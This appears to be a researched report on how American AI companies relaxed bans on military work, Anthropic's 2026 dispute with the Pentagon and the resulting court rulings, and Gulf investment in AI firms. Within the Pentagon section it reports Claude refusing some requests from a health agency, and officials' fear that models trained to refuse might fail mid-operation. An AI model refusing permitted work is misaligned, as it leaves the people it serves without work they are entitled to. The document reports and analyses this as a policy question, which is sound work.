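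On 7 November Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, including on classified systems. The press release, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), promised faster data analysis and better-informed decisions. Palantir's technology chief spoke of an "asymmetric AI advantage" for the US government and its allies, but nobody quoted in the release mentioned China or democracy. A month earlier, however, Dario Amodei had published his essay calling for democracies to gain military superiority through AI. A company can evidently leave its leader's strongest beliefs out of a sales announcement, so the omission is weak evidence that those beliefs played no part.

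OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and command systems, on 4 December 2024. Sam Altman said that OpenAI "supports U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values" and that the partnership would help protect American military personnel (Anduril, 2024). According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, the companies also said the partnership would help the United States keep its edge over China.

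Google dropped its pledges on 4 February 2025. Its 2018 principles had ruled out some uses of AI, including weapons, whatever the benefits. For other technologies that might cause harm, Google would weigh the benefits against the risks. The new principles removed the bans but kept the weighing of benefits against risks, along with a promise to respect international law and human rights. In the post making its case for democratic leadership, Google neither named China nor mentioned that it had dropped the pledges.

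The post appeared weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes the change as part of a broader shift in corporate policy. That January, Meta and Amazon had cut back diversity programmes, which the new administration opposed. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) says the post also came shortly before Google's annual results, though this may have been a coincidence.

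| Change | Main reason the company gave | Did it name China or democracy? | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes "military and warfare" ban, January 2024 | Clearer rules; cybersecurity and help for veterans | Neither | Pentagon interest in language models; Microsoft's defence business |
| Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies, November 2024 | American security and leadership in open-source AI | Both | Reports of Chinese military use of Llama; dispute over the meaning of "open source" |
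| Anthropic partners with Palantir, November 2024 | Faster analysis and better decisions | Neither | Biden's memorandum; Meta's announcement days earlier |
| OpenAI partners with Anduril, December 2024 | Protecting US personnel; democratic values | Both | Meta's and Anthropic's partnerships; Trump's election |
| Google drops weapons and surveillance pledges, February 2025 | Changes in the technology; shared standards; global competition | Democracy only | New administration; rivals' defence partnerships |

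By July 2025, the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic said its agreement was meant to advance "U.S. national security capabilities". Even the full $200 million was less than Google had once expected to earn from Maven in a single year.

Anthropic planned to go further that autumn, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). It would let defence customers use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, where previously they had used it for tasks such as analysing threats. The source said that models had become capable and reliable enough to make wider use safe, and that the change would increase government adoption, neither of which depends on China. In March 2026, Anthropic's public help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), still gave foreign intelligence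 analysis as its example.

### Did the race framing cause the changes?

OpenAI offers the clearest evidence on timing. It lifted its ban on military work in January 2024, for stated reasons unrelated to a rival state. Altman made his public case for a democratic lead in July, the company's national security policy took up democratic values in October, and OpenAI and Anduril cited the American edge over China in December. So OpenAI did not publicly rely on the argument about democracies when it took the first and most important step. Altman had used the China argument in private as early as 2017, so he may have had it in mind all along. But if he did hold that view, OpenAI still kept the ban for years, so something else must explain why it lifted the ban in 2024.

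Most of the changes began too early for Trump's return to office to explain them. OpenAI changed its policy ten months before the election, and Meta announced its change before the result was known. Claude was available on Palantir's platform within days of the vote, so the companies had almost certainly agreed the deal beforehand. The new administration could plausibly have influenced only OpenAI's deal with Anduril and, above all, Google, which had kept its pledge through two earlier administrations.

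Differences between the companies are also evidence against the race framing being the main cause. Amodei had made a much fuller case for democratic military superiority than Google ever did, yet Anthropic kept its restrictions on weapons and in 2026 refused contract terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. Google devoted one short paragraph to democracies and abandoned its ban entirely. If belief in the race determined how far a company would go, Anthropic should have gone further than Google. Belief may still explain why Anthropic wanted to work with defence agencies at all, and why it agreed early on to put its models on classified systems.

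Some companies took military work without relying on the argument about a race with China. Microsoft and Amazon already sold to the government, and Google joined Maven in 2017 to analyse footage for a campaign against the Islamic State. Palantir and Scale AI did use the China argument, but they were established defence suppliers seeking a bigger market. They pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and Transformer reports that the Pentagon's annual request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Scale AI received a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

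The race argument may have influenced companies more through government demand than directly. Officials who believed in a race had reason to buy more AI, and Biden's memorandum encouraged agencies to use it to keep an edge over foreign adversaries. Companies could then relax their policies simply to compete for the work. The size of this effect is uncertain because an army would want software that analyses intelligence or finds security flaws even without a close rival. Language models had also become far more useful since 2018, so companies had more to sell to the Pentagon.

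Money explains the timing reasonably well for OpenAI and Anthropic, young companies that needed large customers. It explains Google's decision less well if only the 2025 contract is counted, since that was tiny for a company of Google's size. Google may have been thinking of much larger cloud contracts, its standing with the new administration, or the risk that its rivals would become the government's regular suppliers. After OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all announced defence partnerships within about a month, a company had more to lose by staying out, and this would have been true even if China had no AI industry.

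The framing was probably more useful as a justification. A company that had promised not to build weapons could say that free societies needed its help, which was much easier to defend in public than saying that competitors were winning contracts. All of these changes opened up new business, so none of them is evidence of conviction in the way that turning away a paying customer would be. Most likely, AI's usefulness, military demand and rivals' deals drove the changes, while the framing increased that demand and gave companies a respectable public reason to meet it.

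### Should companies keep their own bans?

The best ethical case for military work holds whether or not there is an AI race. Democracies have enemies, their soldiers and citizens deserve good protection, and a company that profits from living in a free country has some obligation to help defend it. Clegg made this last point when he wrote that Meta owed its success in part to America's democratic values. Elected governments also have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country defends itself. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026), OpenAI argues that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure, provided that its use reinforces democratic accountability.

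The opposing argument is that a company's refusal can stop harmful uses that the law permits. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has written about AI risks with OpenAI researchers, said that OpenAI's new policy put legality ahead of safety. She said that much of what happens in war is lawful, and that using language models in combat could kill more civilians because the models are biased and produce false statements. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said that Google would now probably work on "deploying technology directly that can kill people". In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts say that American agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass domestic surveillance. A supplier's ban would matter a great deal there because the law does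 not forbid the practice.

A company that declines a contract does not overrule the government, which can hire another company, as the Pentagon did for Maven. The objection about unelected executives becomes serious when only one company can supply what the armed forces need, or when every capable supplier refuses. Neither was true in 2025, when four frontier developers were under contract. By the same reasoning, one company's ban protects nobody if its competitors will do the work. The bans were a meaningful check only while several companies had similar ones, and that stopped being the case in little more than a year.

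Voluntary pledges were always a weak check. OpenAI deleted its ban without telling anyone, Google left the dropped pledges out of its announcement, and Meta's rules bound only people who chose to follow them. A law passed by an elected legislature would be harder to remove and would not give company executives power over defence policy. Until legislatures pass such laws, though, dropping the pledges lets the agencies that want some dangerous uses of AI decide whether to allow them.

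### What could employees still achieve?

Employees had much less success in 2026 than in 2018. When news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. The number later grew to around a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to stop the agreement and called its terms "shameful". Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military. By early May the protest had not changed the contract, and the anonymous researcher hoped at most for more transparency.

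OpenAI's staff may have achieved more. After the company accepted similar terms, employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott also threatened revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the employees.

A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that protest had become harder because layoffs had made workers more cautious and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. The former employee said Google had also closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. The DeepMind researcher said many staff did not know about the 2026 agreement because Google had never clearly announced it.

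None of these reasons has to do with China. The people Nolan interviewed described colleagues who were uninformed or had little leverage. They did not say that the race framing had persuaded those colleagues to accept military work, so the drop in signatures is weak evidence that it did. Google's leaders could also defend the work more easily than in 2018, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused.

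## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. These terms let the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's usage policy prohibits it. Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defence contracts. Two federal courts have since ruled on the designation, with opposite results.

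### The January memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in a 2026 AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which speed would win. He wrote that the armed forces should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and he told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". A weapon whose AI is imperfectly aligned could attack the wrong people. Hegseth gave no evidence that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

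The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in an instruction to build systems whose components the Pentagon can replace as fast as commercial companies do. The public text never names China and refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy".

Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". These two demands conflict when the developer of one of the best models insists on its own limits. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

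The dispute began before the memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it had to remove all usage restrictions before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The memorandum turned that demand on one company into a rule for all companies, which left officials less room to compromise.

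### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then, in July 2025, one of several large AI contracts. By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed other rules to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and in the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

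Dario Amodei defended the last two in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company objected to autonomous weapons for a more practical reason, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. This left open the possibility that a better model could be safe enough.

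Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that a few uses of AI could damage democratic values instead of protecting them, and that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree to what the Pentagon wanted.

### The Pentagon's case

The armed forces answer to an elected president and already work within limits set by Congress and the courts. A supplier that adds its own limits replaces their judgement with that of unelected executives. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it.

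The Pentagon also feared that a model might fail when soldiers depended on it. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" are imprecise, and an officer has no time to negotiate their meaning during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, Anthropic was asking for a say in operations, whatever it intended. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to "mission-critical" suppliers that reserve control over lawful military uses.

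This dependence is worse with AI than with ordinary equipment because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. A customer that wants every new model within a month also depends on the developer's training decisions each time.

Officials could cite earlier incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

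Neither incident is strong evidence. The health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other case, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

The fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle also has little basis. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. It can change Claude only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. There is still a real risk that training has left a model inclined to refuse in some situation that nobody tested, but this is true of every developer's models.

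### From the deadline to the designation

At the end of the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without restrictions.

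At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

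On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two laws. But on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Other agencies had already begun to cut Anthropic off. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blocked or banned Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

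### What its rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Like Google and xAI, it accepted the kind of terms Anthropic had refused. After protests, Altman promised to renegotiate parts of the deal.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", presumably software that checks or blocks some requests. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. He was an angry competitor who had just lost a customer, so his description is poor evidence of what the layer does.

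A safety layer could be stronger than Anthropic's limits in one respect, because software can block a request as it happens, whereas Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep a promise that the company could not check. But the two approaches differ most when a use is dangerous and legal. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allowed it. A company that has agreed to any lawful use has little ground to object if the government asks it to remove a filter that blocks a lawful request. Unless its contract separately prohibits that use, the company can rely only on the law to prevent it, and Anthropic argued that the law was out of date.

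Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. Trade associations that represent large technology companies, including the Information Technology Industry Council, also filed in support. Such companies could want the Pentagon's business and still fear how the Pentagon might treat them in a later disagreement.

### Two laws and two rulings

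Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that must be challenged in different courts. One is Section 3252, a 2010 provision that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. The laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, but a difference between the definitions proved very important.

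| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No (majority); yes (dissent) |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

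In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that Section 3252 covers sabotage and subversion by hostile actors, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. He had skipped required steps, and the record did not show what milder measures he had considered. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

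She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government must prove that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years and never called them a security risk. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had escalated partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public statement.

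The official documents are the best evidence for this conclusion, and the timing is weaker evidence. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement. He told Anthropic that the company could avoid it by accepting the contract terms, and he did not ask it to keep quiet. Publicity may still have provoked him, since newspapers had been reporting on the dispute since January.

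The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took that view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaints about the press. The evidence most naturally suggests that officials were angry about both the refusal and the publicity. No company refused the same terms in silence, so there is no good comparison to show which mattered more.

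The appeals court's main argument concerns the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that FASCSA lists sabotage, malicious additions to a product and the extraction of data, then adds the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that the other items on the list show that "manipulate" means something malicious. Katsas replied that the word has no such fixed meaning and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, though he had "no reason to doubt" that it did so "with noble intentions".

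The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it deferred to him because national security was at stake. It cited Claude's refusals at one agency. It also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent. The war with Iran had begun within days of the breakdown.

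Henderson thought that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252, and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. Her reading would keep the law aimed at saboteurs. The majority's reading is grammatically defensible, but it covers a very wide range of ordinary conduct. All the leading American developers train their models to refuse some requests, so by this definition they all manipulate their models. A defence secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, but could use the same reasoning against OpenAI or Google. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

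Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Former national security officials, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta supported the company earlier in the case. Their support suggests that people can take military needs seriously without siding with the Pentagon, though it does not settle what the statute means.

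The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the FASCSA designation remained in force.

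### A risk the government kept using

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Some contractors received instructions to remove Claude from particular systems and products. But in mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to the law firm Steptoe. Contractors had to decide whether to rebuild their products to comply with a ban that was not fully in effect.

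The government kept using Anthropic's models. They supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview and later gave government partners access. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. On 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration with senior White House officials.

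Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its unusual skill at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. An official could consider a model useful for defending networks and still not want it in a weapon. The phase-out also explains some of the wartime use, since removing the model suddenly could have endangered soldiers. These points would justify keeping Claude out of certain systems, but they do not fit Michael's description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose models might contain hidden biases or backdoors, because network defence is one of the last places to install such a model. Lin treated the continued collaboration as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and the collaboration is hard to explain otherwise.

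In November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael gave a simpler reason. He told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it did not allow battlefield management or weapons development. His description does not match other accounts of Anthropic's terms. RedState, which welcomed the September ruling, writes that Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and the district court found that the company had been willing to drop everything except the two limits.

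Anthropic's stock market listing, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, was a sign that the company had survived. That was far more than any defence contract could be worth. But Lin's orders had blocked the widest measures since March, so the listing does not show that Anthropic could have withstood them in full.

### Whose race was it?

The memorandum is the clearest case so far of race framing turned into a contract requirement. Hegseth argued that the race required speed, and that speed required removing anything that might hold the armed forces back, including suppliers' rules. But the race framing does not fully explain the dispute. The Pentagon made its demand before he wrote the memorandum, and a military with no close rival would also dislike suppliers' restrictions. When Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment, they wrote about who commands the armed forces, and neither mentioned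 China.

The race argument also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep Claude. If winning depends on having the best models within weeks, excluding one of the few companies at the frontier makes little sense. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the same meeting in which he threatened to ban it. Belief in the race could have led him to accept two narrow limits in exchange for a better model, but he decided that control over suppliers mattered more. Competition with China did not require that choice.

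Commercial competition had a more direct effect than rivalry with China, because it made Anthropic's refusal easy to punish. Hegseth told Anthropic that he could do without it because other companies had never raised the same concerns. This is unusually good evidence, since he said it privately to the company itself and the government does not dispute it. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all kept the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel the whole industry. The companies that signed were Anthropic's American competitors, and each of them gained from its exclusion.

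Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can want democracies to lead in AI without agreeing to everything a democratic government asks. Amodei had argued that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries, and the two limits follow closely from that exception. He kept to them when he stood to lose billions of dollars, which is better evidence of his conviction than an essay. The protests against OpenAI's deal later suggested that refusing also had some commercial benefits.

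Anthropic still conceded a lot under pressure. In 2024 its exceptions for government agencies did not extend to malicious cyber operations or to designing or using weapons. By early 2026 it was defending only two prohibitions, one of which it might lift when its models improved. The government got most of what it wanted through negotiation, then punished the company for refusing the rest. Under the September ruling, it could do the same to any other developer that refuses its terms.

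## Do companies apply the democratic standard to their own investors and customers?

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve users in China, and both have taken money from Gulf monarchies. The refusal follows easily from the argument that authoritarian governments would misuse AI, but accepting the money is harder to reconcile with that argument.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already barred people in certain countries, including China, from using Claude, but Chinese companies got round this by signing up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic addressed this gap on 4 September 2025. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company no longer serves any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent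 owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

If a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a start-up in Singapore, the start-up cannot use Claude. If it owns 40 percent, the start-up passes the numerical test but could still fail the broader one about control. Anthropic does not explain how it counts a chain of owners. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a start-up, it has a majority at each step, but multiplying the shares gives it only 36 percent of the start-up. Since the rule is about control, the majority at each step is probably what matters.

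Anthropic's ban on sales to majority Chinese-owned companies also affects customers who use Claude through another company's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could cover.

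Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who run those companies want. Its second reason was partly commercial. It feared that Chinese-owned customers would distil its models and "compete globally" with American and allied companies.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports an Anthropic executive's estimate that the policy would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". That is at least as much as Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract, which had a ceiling of $200 million. The estimate is the company's own, and some of the lost customers might have used Claude to build competing products. Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up revenue to act on its view of China.

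Other American developers mostly restricted Chinese access based on customers' location. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) notes that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Anthropic, however, was the first major American AI company to refuse customers because of their majority owners. Meta could not have enforced such a rule on its open-weight Llama models.

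Anthropic also has difficulty enforcing its rule. The rule stops a subsidiary that signs up under its own name, but not a developer that uses fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did. The company has since tightened its controls. By November 2026 it was also blocking people who travelled to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*.

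The rule also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes as countries the United States classifies as adversaries. Many other authoritarian governments can force a company to hand over data, so the list would be much longer if Anthropic applied only its reasoning about legal compulsion.

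### OpenAI's "democratic AI" in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and gives their citizens customised versions of ChatGPT. Partner countries also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's AI infrastructure project, which began in the United States. OpenAI aimed for ten projects under the programme in the first phase and planned to coordinate them with the US government (OpenAI, 2025).

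OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. OpenAI's *Ideas to power democratic AI* (2025) identified China, with its "autocratic version of AI", as the competitor.

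The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, of which 200 megawatts would start running in 2026. In return, the UAE would invest in American data centres. OpenAI's partners included the Emirati AI company G42 as well as Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

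OpenAI's definition concerns how people and governments use AI, not how a country chooses its rulers, so a monarchy could in principle meet it. But the company announced the programme without setting a test that partners had to pass. The condition about government control is also the hardest to trust where voters cannot remove the government.

Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* noted that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with a history of human rights violations. It also objected that the US government would in effect have to approve another country's "sovereign" AI project. Together, these criticisms suggest that Washington's approval mattered more to the programme than a partner's political system did.

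Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the programme by arguing that it would help countries determine their own future in AI, since few can afford to build a competitor (Fortune, 2025). This is a reasonable argument about national independence, but not about democracy, because a government can gain more control over its AI even if its citizens have no control over the government.

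In November 2026 another OpenAI executive, Rod Solaimani, gave more practical reasons. He told the Emirati state news agency that talks with the UAE began in 2023 and focused on whether there would be enough chips and energy, and on which countries had the vision to use AI for their people (WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026)). His account may be selective, because he was praising a partner in that partner's own media, but it is plausible because the UAE can build power plants quickly. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that new data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, whereas Emirati state-backed bodies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the data centres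 now in the UAE.

OpenAI expanded the partnership that month by signing four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one with the state oil company ADNOC and a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to spread AI through government, business and education. Another commits OpenAI to help turn the emirate's regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that officials can use AI to check permit applications. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports only one pilot so far, on food imports. Officials make the final decisions, and the system links each assessment to the regulation it is based on.

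These safeguards protect applicants from mistakes, but they would do little to stop a government from using the same technology to gain control over its people. The pilot on food imports is not itself a tool of repression. Whether OpenAI meets its own definition depends on what it would refuse to let the government do.

In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and the following month Iran's armed forces released a video that named the Stargate data centre there as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the video's map showed the site beside an air base that American aircraft use. Unnamed sources told Reuters that by September the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the change.

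In late October The National still expected the first 200 megawatts to start running by the end of the year, though it was unclear how far the work had progressed. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work had "never stopped". Everything beyond the one-gigawatt cluster is still only planned.

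### Money from the Gulf

Stargate had Emirati money before OpenAI for Countries existed: MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, was one of OpenAI's partners when the American project was announced in January 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils global initiative to support democratic AI development*. OpenAI signed its four agreements in November 2026 while it was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that MGX took part days later in the first stage of a funding round that brought in $11 billion.

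The timing does not prove that the agreements were a condition of the investment, but OpenAI had little room to be selective about investors. It had first hoped to raise at least $30 billion but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI also raised money in the Gulf. In February 2026, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI and became a significant minority shareholder.

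Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that Anthropic declined Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. But in July 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he added, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

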